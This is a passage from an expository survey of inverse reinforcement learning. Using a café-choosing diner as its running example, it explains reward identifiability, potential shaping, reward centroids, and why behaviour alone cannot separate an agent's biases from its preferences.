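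*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns this idea into a general recipe called GenPQR. It starts from the fact that the logarithm of a soft-optimal policy with $\lambda = 1$ is always a reward that fits that policy. If the diner's reward is $\log 0.9$ for turning left and $\log 0.1$ for turning right, the softmax formula returns 90% and 10%.

This reward looks like a love of routine, because it is higher for whatever the diner does more often. Suppose her reward for each turn really were the logarithm of the share of past lunches on which she made it, and she thought only about today. If she had turned left on 90% of past days, she would turn left today with probability 0.9. The same holds for any frequencies above zero, so a familiarity reward can account for her steady 90% regardless of what actually caused it.

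To get a more useful answer, the analyst must add a *normalisation*, a condition that singles out one reward. The condition might set the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state, or fix the average reward of the actions. The recipe then has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to predict the agent's action from its state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities.
2. Use a series of regressions to estimate how these logarithms add up over time, following a reference policy that comes from the normalisation.
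3. Subtract the reference policy's value in each state, so that the result satisfies the normalisation.

If the reward for turning right is set to zero, the reward for turning left is 2.2. If the two rewards must average zero, they are 1.1 for left and −1.1 for right. The difference between them is the same in both cases because the diner's future doesn't depend on her turn. In more complex environments, different normalisations still rank any two policies the same way while the environment and the discount factor stay fixed, but the rankings can differ once either changes.

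The 2025 paper compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that needs many examples of one reference action. In simulations with 40 actions, where those examples were scarce, DeepPQR's average squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. In simulations with 20 actions, adding 5,000 separate records of how well things turned out in each state, with no record of the action taken, cut the error by about half compared with GenPQR using behaviour alone. For the diner, the equivalent would be a survey of how satisfied people were with lunch, which would provide information about rewards that a count of left turns doesn't contain.

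### How much data is enough?

Earlier guarantees for IRL bounded how far the recovered behaviour falls short of the best fit. This bound shrank with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so a hundred times as much data made it only ten times smaller. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a suitable measure of this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, as does the squared error in the reward weights. They also proved that no method can do much better on the weights in environments without randomness.

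One method looks for the reward under which the recorded behaviour comes closest to optimal. With unlimited data, this gives the same answer as maximising the likelihood of that behaviour. With limited data, the two approaches still agree if the environment is deterministic, but randomness in the environment can lead them to different answers and make the likelihood much harder to maximise.

The theorem assumes that the modelled agent chooses soft-optimally, that its reward is a weighted sum of listed features, and that every weight affects its behaviour. If the real agent doesn't fit the model, the theorem still holds, but the estimates converge on the best-fitting weights, which may not describe what the agent values. More data would lead an observer of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers more quickly to the best explanation in terms of lanes and turns, even if that explanation was wrong.

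The rate also doesn't show how hard it is to estimate the reward of an agent that almost always does the same thing. The theorem measures errors in the weights by how much they affect behaviour, and a large error in such an agent's reward may barely affect its behaviour. From 1,000 lunches with 90% at A, an observer can estimate the diner's gap of 2.2 with a typical error of about 0.1. If 99.9% are at A, the gap is $\log 999$, or about 6.9, and the typical error from 1,000 lunches is about 1. Reducing it to about 0.1 would take roughly 90,000 lunches.

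The 1,000 lunches also have a 37% chance of including no visit to B, which would make the estimated gap infinite. The usual remedy is to set a minimum for the estimated probabilities. With a minimum of 1%, the estimated gap cannot exceed $\log 99$, about 4.6, so by setting the minimum the observer is again choosing the size of the preference.

### A preference that seems to grow

Suppose a short-sighted, soft-optimal diner always values A's lunch 0.2 of a good meal more than B's, but her choices become less random as she settles. At first $\lambda$ is 0.091 and she goes to A on 90% of days. Later $\lambda$ is 0.029 and she goes on 99.9%. A's advantage divided by $\lambda$ has risen from 2.2 to 6.9. An observer who assumes $\lambda$ stayed at 0.091 would conclude that A's advantage grew from 0.2 to 0.63 of a good meal, even though her liking for A never changed.

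The same thing happens with the upper-confidence-bound diner from the previous section, who is not soft-optimal and values only good food. The table shows the result of applying the same formula, the logarithm of the ratio of visits to A to visits to B, to her approximate visits in each period.

| Lunches | Share at A | Inferred gap, in units of choice noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 71% | 0.9 |
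| 101 to 1,000 | 89% | 2.1 |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 98% | 3.9 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 99.8% | 6.2 |

Her exploration bonus favours the café she has visited less, but an observer could easily mistake her behaviour for a growing preference for familiar cafés. If they added "number of past lunches at A" to the list of features, it would get a positive weight, because the more often she has been to A, the more reliably she goes there.

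Letting $\lambda$ vary over time does not solve the problem by itself, because a growing preference and shrinking noise can produce the same behaviour. The inferred direction of the preference is more reliable, since changing $\lambda$ never reverses the order of the rewards.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make the related criticism that likelihood methods tend to give high rewards to whatever an agent does often, even when it isn't the best choice. They return to inequalities like Ng and Russell's, but allow for mistakes. The observer states an upper limit on the reward each agent could be losing through imperfect choices, and keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. If several imperfect agents share a goal, the observer keeps only the reward functions consistent with all of them. Kim and colleagues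 prove that adding agents never enlarges this set, and that under some conditions it closes in on the right one even if none of the agents is close to optimal.

In a simplified version for the diner, suppose the observer allows her to lose up to 0.02 of a good meal per lunch. At 90%, A could be better by at most 0.2, since a tenth of her lunches are at B, or B could be better by about 0.02. At 99.9%, her rare visits to B lose her so little that A's advantage could be as large as a full good meal. As she settles, the inferred preference no longer grows, but the range of possible preferences widens, which is a fairer description of what her routine reveals. However, the observer chose the limit of 0.02, and a limit of 0.01 would have ruled out the true gap of 0.2 while she was still going to A on only 90% of days.

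## Which reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well?

Every method in the previous section had to choose among rewards that fit the same behaviour. If an observer knows an agent's policy exactly, formulas give the complete set of these rewards. For a soft-optimal agent, the set always includes a reward for doing what the agent usually does.

In this section, the state is the café where the diner is eating today, and the action is which way she turns at the corner at noon the next day. Left always leads to A and right to B. Her discount factor is 0.9.

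### When the diner is optimal

Suppose the diner turns left every day and the observer assumes that she is optimal. As with Ng and Russell's inequalities, a constant reward fits her behaviour, and so does any positive multiple of a reward that fits. Cao and colleagues add a reward that can be constructed without considering the agent's motives. It gives the same positive amount in every state for the action the agent takes there, and nothing for any other action. For the diner, this means rewarding left turns. She then receives the largest possible reward every day, so no other policy can do better.

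Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the full set. Choose any number $\psi(s)$ as the value of each state, and then set the rewards so that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. If both cafés have a value of 10, turning left must pay exactly 1, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Turning right can pay anything less than 1, whether 0.99 or minus a million. Every reward that makes the same actions optimal has this form.

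### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward leave the best policies alone in every environment. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a family of such changes, called *potential shaping*. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a long path, these payments cancel, apart from the first:

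$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on where the agent starts, so shaping raises or lowers the value of every policy by the same amount.

For example, give café A a potential of 1 and café B a potential of 0. Going from B to A then adds 0.9 to the reward, going from A to B subtracts 1, staying at A subtracts 0.1, and staying at B changes nothing. For a diner who starts at A, goes to B and comes back, the additions total −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19. If she stays at A on both days, they total −0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.19. The additions therefore have no effect on what she does, though someone who read the shaped reward as a description of her feelings would think that she hates leaving A and is delighted to get back.

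Rewards that fit an optimal agent's behaviour can differ by more than shaping, because they can make the rejected actions worse by any amount. They can't differ in this way for a soft-optimal agent, because how often it chooses an action depends on how much worse that action is.

### Every reward behind a soft-optimal policy

From now on the diner is soft-optimal with $\lambda = 1$, and she turns left on 90% of days, whichever café she ate at the day before. A constant reward no longer fits, because she would turn left on only 50% of days. Doubling her rewards doesn't fit either, because it would raise the 90% to almost 99%. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that papers often use the constant reward to show that IRL is ambiguous, wrongly suggesting that no reward is ever identifiable.

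Even so, a great deal of ambiguity remains. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer who knows the policy $\pi$ can choose *any* function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and exactly one reward will then give the agent that value function and that policy:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right].$$

The theorem requires every action to have a probability above zero. The value function here includes the small bonus for varied choices that machine-learning researchers use to explain soft-optimal behaviour.

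Half of the proof is a rearrangement. A soft-optimal agent with value function $V$ satisfies

$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] - V(s),$$

so anyone who knows $\pi$ and $V$ can solve for the reward. The other half shows that an agent with the reward $f$ really does end up with the value function $v$. Let $V$ be its true value function and let $g(s) = (V(s) - v(s))/\lambda$ be the error. Substituting $f$ into the equation for $V$ leaves

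$$\exp\left(g(s)\right) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\left(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[g(s')\right]\right).$$

From the state where the error is largest, the errors one step later cannot be larger, so the largest error is at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, the largest error cannot be positive. By the same argument, the smallest error cannot be negative, so the error is zero everywhere.

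We can reach the same answer faster by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state, which are the values $v(s)$. The diner has four rewards and two observed frequencies, so her behaviour leaves two numbers undetermined. One is a constant added to every reward, and the other is the difference in value between being at A and being at B.

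The terms in $v$ are potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$, so every reward that fits a soft-optimal agent equals $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the agent's choice frequencies, plus a shaping term.

### A reward for doing the usual thing

The simplest choice is to set $v$ to zero in every state. The formula then becomes

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is the familiarity reward from which GenPQR starts. The theorem shows where it belongs in the full set: it is the candidate under which every state has a value of zero.

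For the diner, this familiarity reward gives $\log 0.9 = -0.105$ for turning left and $\log 0.1 = -2.303$ for turning right. The negative signs don't matter, because adding 2.303 to both gives 2.20 and 0 without changing her behaviour. Her reward averages $-0.325$ a day, and her bonus of 0.325 for varied choices exactly cancels it, so her value is zero at both cafés, as it should be.

A different choice of $v$ gives an explanation in which repetition earns no reward. Let the value of being at A exceed the value of being at B by $\log 9 / 0.9 = 2.44$. The rewards for turning left and right are then equal, and the reward for being at A is 2.44 higher than the reward for being at B. This is more than the 2.20 for turning left in the familiarity reward because she has to wait a day for her lunch, and a reward tomorrow counts for only 0.9 of its size.

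The observer can also mix the two explanations. The table gives five rewards that all produce exactly the same 90%.

| Value of A minus value of B | Extra reward for turning left | Extra reward for being at A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 2.44 | 0 | 2.44 |
| 4.88 | −2.20 | 4.88 |
| −2.44 | 4.39 | −2.44 |

The diner in the last row dislikes café A and goes there only because she loves turning left, while the diner in the fourth row dislikes turning left but does so to reach the café. Every row makes the same predictions about how often the diner turns left after lunch at A and after lunch at B, so watching for longer can't distinguish between them.

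The familiarity reward's perfect fit is very weak evidence for it, since the reward perfectly fits any frequencies above zero.

The familiarity reward also looks less natural if it has to respond to her actual record. The short-sighted diner in the previous section, whose reward for each turn was the logarithm of its share of past lunches, tends to stay at 90%. If that reward is multiplied by $k = 2$, a record of 90% makes her turn left on almost 99% of days, and she drifts towards always turning left. With $k = 0.5$, she turns left on only 75% of days and drifts towards choosing at random. Familiarity alone therefore keeps her at a steady 90% only if its strength happens to match the noise in her choices exactly, which would be quite a coincidence. A mixture of familiarity and a preference for A's food doesn't need this coincidence. With $k = 0.5$, she also stays at 90% if there is an immediate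 reward gap of 1.10 in favour of A's food. Other values of $k$ below 1 work too, with a larger gap when familiarity is weaker and a smaller one when it is stronger. A partial taste for familiarity is therefore harder to dismiss than a pure one.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One popular way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Cao and colleagues show when such a reward exists. If the rewards for two actions in the same state are equal, any difference in how often the agent takes them must come from where they lead. For the diner, this gives one equation for each café she might be leaving:

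$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{left} \mid s)}{\pi(\text{right} \mid s)} = 0.9\left(v(A) - v(B)\right).$$

She turns left 90% of the time from either café, so both equations give a difference of 2.44. Only the third row of the table satisfies the assumption, with a reward of 0 for turning left and 2.44 for being at A.

Her behaviour could have ruled out every state-only reward. If she turned left on 90% of days after lunch at A but only 60% after lunch at B, the two equations would give 2.44 and 0.45, which cannot both be right. Cao and colleagues suggest that an observer could then look for the values that come closest to satisfying all the equations, which here gives 1.45. The resulting reward gives about 0.96 for being at A and another 0.90 for going back to the same café as the day before. The second part looks like a taste for familiarity, but this reward is again only one of many that fit.

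Even if a state-only reward exists, it may not be unique. Suppose all the diner's meals alternate between lunch and dinner. Adding 0.9 to the reward for every lunch and subtracting 1 from the reward for every dinner doesn't change her behaviour, because the reward for a dinner one step later is multiplied by 0.9 and the two changes cancel. Her choices therefore can't show whether she prefers lunches or dinners. When the result of each action is certain, avoiding this problem requires a chain of comparisons that connects all the states. Two states are directly connected if the agent can choose between them from some state, which may be one of the two. At the corner, the diner can always choose between A and B, so her state-only reward is unique up to a constant.

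She must also have some influence over where she ends up. Kim and colleagues (2021) imagine an environment where the next state is completely random whatever the agent does. Even if one state were worth 10 more than each of the others, a soft-optimal agent would still choose its actions at random, as if every state were equally good.

In the café example, the observer rules out a reward for familiar actions by assuming that turning left is not rewarding in itself, which the data do not show. This assumption still allows a reward for familiar places. The 2.44 for being at A could come from the food, or from eating in a room where she knows every table. If she is settled, her record of visits hardly changes from one day to the next, so a reward for being where she has often been looks like a fixed reward for being at A.

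### A last day, and a list of features

A different assumption can separate a reward for turning left from a reward for being at A. Kim and colleagues let the reward depend on both state and action, but require it to stay the same over time. They consider an agent whose actions have deterministic results and whose task ends on a known day. Earlier choices reflect both immediate and later rewards, but the final choice reflects only the immediate reward, which helps the observer tell the two apart.

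Suppose the diner is about to leave the city. On her last day she still turns left or right at the corner, but then catches her train without having lunch. If she gets a reward of 2.20 for turning left, she still does so with a probability of 90%. If she instead gets 2.44 for being at A, turning left no longer brings her any reward, so the probability falls to 50%. On every earlier day, she turns left 90% of the time under either reward function.

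Kim and colleagues proved that an agent's behaviour determines its reward up to a constant if the task is long enough, the agent can get from any situation to any other, and no number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all possible round trips. Alternating lunches and dinners break the last condition, because every round trip takes an even number of steps. An option to stay in the same place satisfies it, because a round trip can then take a single step. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to learn what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay still.

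In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) showed how to compute quickly whether an agent's behaviour determines a unique reward, including in environments with some randomness. They tested the method on a five-by-five grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring square or leaves it where it is. With 15 steps, the reward was unique up to a constant, but not when they removed the chance of staying on the same square.

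These results assume that the agent knows when its task will end, takes the end into account, and has a reward that does not change as the end approaches. But a diner's reward might well change if she is sentimental about her last walk down the left street. An observer who watches an ordinary month of lunches also does not see the last day.

Shehab and colleagues also show that if the observer assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, only the candidates that those features can express remain. For the diner, the weight must be 2.44 if the only feature is "at A", and 2.20 if the only feature is "turned left". Either assumption gives a single exact answer, but the two answers explain why she goes to A in opposite ways. If the observer includes both features, every row of the table is possible again.

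### When the ambiguity is harmless

For many uses, an observer doesn't need to know exactly which reward function is right. To describe when this is so, Skalse and Abate group all possible reward functions by the behaviour they produce, and call this division an *invariance partition*. The ambiguity is harmless for a given question if, within each group, all the rewards lead to the same answer.

The familiarity reward and the reward for being at A agree on how much better it is for the diner to always turn left than to always turn right. If she starts at A and her bonus for varied choices is left out, the familiarity reward gives totals of −1.05 for always turning left and −23.03 for always turning right, while the reward for being at A gives 24.41 and 2.44. Apart from rounding, the difference is 21.97 in both cases. Skalse and Abate prove that the agreement already seen between GenPQR's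 normalisations extends to all rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent, again only while the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Someone who only wants to choose good lunches for her at this corner can therefore use any row of the table.

For an optimal agent, the guarantee is weaker. The observer learns which policies are best, but usually not how the others compare. If there were a third café, C, and the diner always went to A, her choices would not show whether she preferred B or C.

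Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on what follows an action, which adds another kind of ambiguity. At A, where the meal is good with probability 0.7, a diner who gets 1 from a good meal and 0 from a bad one has an average reward of 0.7. So does a diner who gets 0.4 from a good meal and 1.4 from a bad one. This ambiguity doesn't affect which street the diner should take, but it would matter to a cook deciding whether to improve the meals, because the second diner prefers bad ones.

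We can't tell from her behaviour whether she likes turning left for its own sake, because the same behaviour group in the table contains some rewards under which she does and some under which she doesn't. Cleverer statistics won't help. Skalse and Abate point out that anything calculated from a policy is at least as ambiguous as the policy. That includes a count of left turns, a measure of how predictable she is, and the output of a neural network trained on data about her lunches. Data from more than one environment can help narrow the set of possible rewards, though.

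### Picking one candidate

If an application needs a single reward, someone has to choose one from those that fit the behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) groups existing approaches by how cautious they are. "Best-case" methods take any reward that fits and rely on it being the right one. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy with the smallest loss under whichever candidate reward is least favourable to it. "On-average" methods choose the policy with the smallest average loss over the candidates, under some weighting.

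Lazzati and Metelli prefer averages, but object to the common practice of treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. In some environments, this makes certain policies more probable than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They therefore weight the rewards so that all the relevant policies are equally probable, and take the *centroid*, or average, of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Planning with the average reward gives the same policy as minimising the average loss.

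For a soft-optimal agent, the rescaled centroid is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is the familiarity reward. The theorem of Cao and colleagues shows why. Lazzati and Metelli let the value of each state range equally far above and below zero, so averaging over these values cancels all the terms in $v$ and leaves only the logarithm. For an optimal agent, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the action the agent took in each state it visited and 0 to the others.

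Lazzati and Metelli note that the centroid favours repeating the demonstrated actions as much as possible. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, they reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right, and the policy from the centroid still tried to repeat the expert's actions. This is not evidence that agents like routine, because Lazzati and Metelli use the centroid as a sensible compromise when the observer has no other information, and do not assume that it is the agent's true reward.

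The result also depends on how the observer describes the actions, even when the record of lunches is the same. If the diner's actions are "turn left" and "turn right", the centroid predicts that she will still turn left after the cafés swap premises. If they are "go to A" and "go to B", it predicts that she will follow A to its new street.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for simple explanations of behaviour. They let the reward change over time, which allows many more reward functions to explain the same behaviour, and then choose the one that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period of constant reward until no constant reward fits, then starting a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. They also propose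 looking for rewards that use the fewest features, without specifying the features beforehand.

If the diner is leaving the city, we can choose between the rewards by counting how often each has to change. Suppose she turns left with a probability of 90% every day until the last, when it falls to 50%. A constant reward of 2.44 for being at A explains this, whereas a familiarity reward would have to change on the last day. If the probability is still 90% on the last day, the familiarity reward is the one that never has to change. But if she is staying in the city and the observer sees only ordinary days, every reward in the table stays constant over time. They also need the same number of features, because a constant reward can serve as its own single feature.

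## Can an agent's errors and its reward be inferred together?

In the previous section, the observer always knew how the diner chose and only had to work out her reward. Real people put things off, forget, misjudge odds and act out of habit, so an observer also has to learn how they turn rewards into behaviour.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether behaviour alone can reveal both. Whatever turns an agent's reward function into behaviour is its *planner*. Formally, a planner $p$ takes any reward function $R$ and returns a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the observed policy $\pi$ if

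$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The setup generously assumes that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up, so watching the agent further would add no information.

Even this observer cannot rule out any reward function. If the planner is the rule "turn left every day, whatever the reward", then every reward function is compatible with a diner who turns left every day, whether it rewards good food, bad food or eating at café B. Watching her in other environments may not help, because a planner can be just as arbitrary there.

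This ignorance could lead to bad decisions. Suppose an assistant has to choose the diner's lunches, and her reward for each street could be anything from −1 to 1. If the assistant always goes left, she might get −1 when the right street would have given her 1, which is the largest possible loss, 2 per lunch. If the assistant tosses a coin each day, she loses at most 1 per lunch on average, and no other rule has a smaller worst case. Mindermann and Armstrong take the general result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that every policy risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

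### Explanations that fit any policy

The table lists five pairs that are compatible with always turning left, starting with the one most people would find sensible.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What the pair implies about the diner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better café | 0.7 | 0.5 | She wants good food and goes where it is |
| Indifferent: turns left whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | She values nothing and acts out of habit |
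| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | She values doing what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | She hates turning left and always does what she hates |
| Picks the worse café | −0.7 | −0.5 | She wants bad food and always avoids it |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the three middle pairs degenerate. Anyone can write them down from the policy alone, and every policy has its own versions of them.

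The greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does is the purest form of the familiarity explanation, in which the diner gets everything she wants. The indifferent planner with no reward explains her behaviour as pure habit, in which she wants nothing. Both explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and she never makes a mistake under either.

The greedy pair describes a love of the familiar only because the diner has settled habits. If her policy included trying each new café on its opening day, the pair would assign a reward of 1 to that visit too, even though the café would be unfamiliar.

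In the last row, the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner is replaced with one that treats each reward as its opposite. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same while the inferred preferences are reversed. The same change can be made to any pair of planner and reward.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists who have too many explanations often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then argued as follows:

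1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward. This takes one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can turn it into any of the three degenerate pairs with a few more instructions, so these pairs are not much longer than the policy.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible.

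Suppose that the shortest program for the diner's policy has 10,000 bits and that each conversion adds at most 100. Then every explanation of her behaviour needs at least 9,900 bits, and the familiarity pair needs at most 10,100. If the observer halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit, a sensible explanation of 10,500 bits is at least $2^{400}$ times less probable a priori than the familiarity pair. Reversing a planner and its reward also takes very little code, so the observer cannot even use simplicity to determine whether the diner likes good food or bad food.

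Mindermann and Armstrong think the sensible explanation is longer, but they call this part a conjecture. In one experiment they discuss, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, but people disagree about this across cultures, and a person's own answer sometimes changes with the order of the questions. Mindermann and Armstrong add that philosophers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success, which is suggestive but could have other explanations.

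The conjecture is less convincing for simple artificial agents. The shortest description of a chess program's policy may well be "search for moves that lead to checkmate", which already contains a sensible planner and reward. But the observer could also use that description to define a reward of 1 for doing whatever such a program would do. This explanation is only slightly longer, so simplicity favours the sensible one only slightly, if at all.

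The proven part of the argument rests on a premise about the programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and every other pair is enormously long. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the basic steps of the argument, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing both, add only a few instructions. Ordinary languages seem to meet this condition. The familiarity pair would be long only in a language whose designer had already decided against that explanation.

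Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong sketch a proof that counting running time does not exclude the familiarity pair. Its greedy planner would ordinarily run the whole policy each time it checked an action's reward, but a programmer can write a greedy planner that recognises this kind of reward and runs the policy only once. Limiting only the complexity of the reward still allows the habit pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the familiarity pair.

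### What else the observer can use

No real observer knows an agent's whole policy, but most know something besides its behaviour. People regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational), and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone.

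A few modest assumptions would rule out most rows of the table. If people are better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the last two rows. If everyone values something, we can rule out the habit row, although a diner could still value food and turn left out of habit. If diners care only about what they eat, we can rule out the familiarity row too, but an observer who assumes this has dismissed a real love of routine without evidence.

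Kim and colleagues (2026) put a limit on how much reward each agent could be losing, instead of choosing a particular planner. This limit is still a normative assumption. It rules out the diner who always does what she hates, because she loses as much reward as possible, but keeps the one who gets a reward of 1 for every left turn, because she loses none.

The observer could also try to learn the planner from data, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) did in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. If the observer already knows what people want in some tasks, it can infer their biases from their behaviour there and allow for the same biases in tasks where the reward is unknown. Without such tasks, the observer can start with a nearly soft-optimal planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that the 2019 study found significant practical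 difficulties.

Studying familiarity raises a further difficulty. Suppose researchers pay the diner a euro each time she picks the better of two boxes, and she keeps opening her usual box for a while after it becomes the worse one. If she wants only money, this is a bias, and the researchers should allow for it when they interpret her lunches. But if she also enjoys opening a familiar box, they have mistaken a preference for an error. The experiment therefore relies on an assumption about whether she likes familiarity, which is what the researchers are trying to find out.

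Evidence from inside the agent is more promising. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a poker player with a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Her opponent has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. These opposite rewards lead to the same action. If the player were a computer program, its code could show whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from the opponent's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were high or low. A reader would still have to establish that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that.

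### A bias misread as a taste

Most observers assume a particular planner, usually a soft-optimal one, and hope that it is close enough to the agent's own. If it isn't, they are likely to mistake some of the agent's errors for preferences. In an essay on this problem, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted a walk.

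Their worked example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work gives her a reward of −1, and finishing gives her an unknown reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. An optimal agent would do the work on the first day or never, because waiting only reduces the reward. Alice waits until the last possible day.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two observers who updated their estimates of $R$ every day. One assumed that Alice acted optimally apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, this observer was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort it took. When Alice finally wrote the paper, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the observer now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The other observer allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, and never became confident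 that she did not care about finishing.

This observer did better because procrastination was already on the list of possible explanations. A bias that nobody has thought of would still look like a preference, and the observer might not notice the mistake because its predictions could still be accurate. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly.

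Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with several kinds of irrationality. Irrational behaviour sometimes made the reward easier to infer when the observer knew which kind of irrationality the agent had. When the observer instead assumed that every agent was soft-optimal, the results were much worse, and this wrong assumption affected them far more than the kind of irrationality did. In one case, an agent that planned no more than four steps ahead took a nearby reward because a more distant one was beyond that limit. The observer wrongly concluded that the distant reward could not be much larger.

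### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about the planner still let an observer infer a usable reward. They assumed the observer has unlimited data but is wrong about how the agent chooses, and asked whether the inferred reward would always have the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order.

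An observer who wrongly assumes that the agent is optimal has no guarantee of finding the policies that are best under the agent's reward, whatever planner the agent actually uses. An observer who uses the softmax formula, valuing each action as if the agent behaved optimally afterwards, will find those policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. But to rank all policies correctly, this observer can be wrong only about $\lambda$.

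Suppose there is a third café, C, much worse than B. The diner goes to A, the best café, on 70% of days and picks between the other two by tossing a coin. A softmax observer will correctly conclude that A is best, but will wrongly conclude that B and C are equally good.

The same rule shows when a habit is harmless. If the diner turns left on most days out of habit and A is the best café, the observer still gets the best policy right. But if A's cook leaves and the diner keeps turning left on most days, the observer will wrongly conclude that A is still the best café.

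Neither kind of observer can safely be wrong about the discount factor or how the environment works. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct answer. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the possible error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards score close to 0.5. They proved that if the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next, and the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5.

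The reason is potential shaping, which cancels out at only one discount factor. Suppose the diner can either eat at B today or book a table today and eat at A tomorrow. Take any reward that fits her behaviour, add 90 to the reward for booking and subtract 100 from the reward for eating at A. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel, so an observer who assumes 0.9 cannot tell the two rewards apart. If her discount factor is really 0.89, the same changes make booking look better by 90 − 89 = 1, which is the reward for a good meal.

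An error about the environment has a similar effect. One diner gets a reward of 1 from a good meal and 0 from a bad one, and the other gets 0.4 and 1.4. Their average rewards at A are equal only if the chance of a good meal is 0.7. If the chance is really 0.6, their averages are 0.6 and 0.8.

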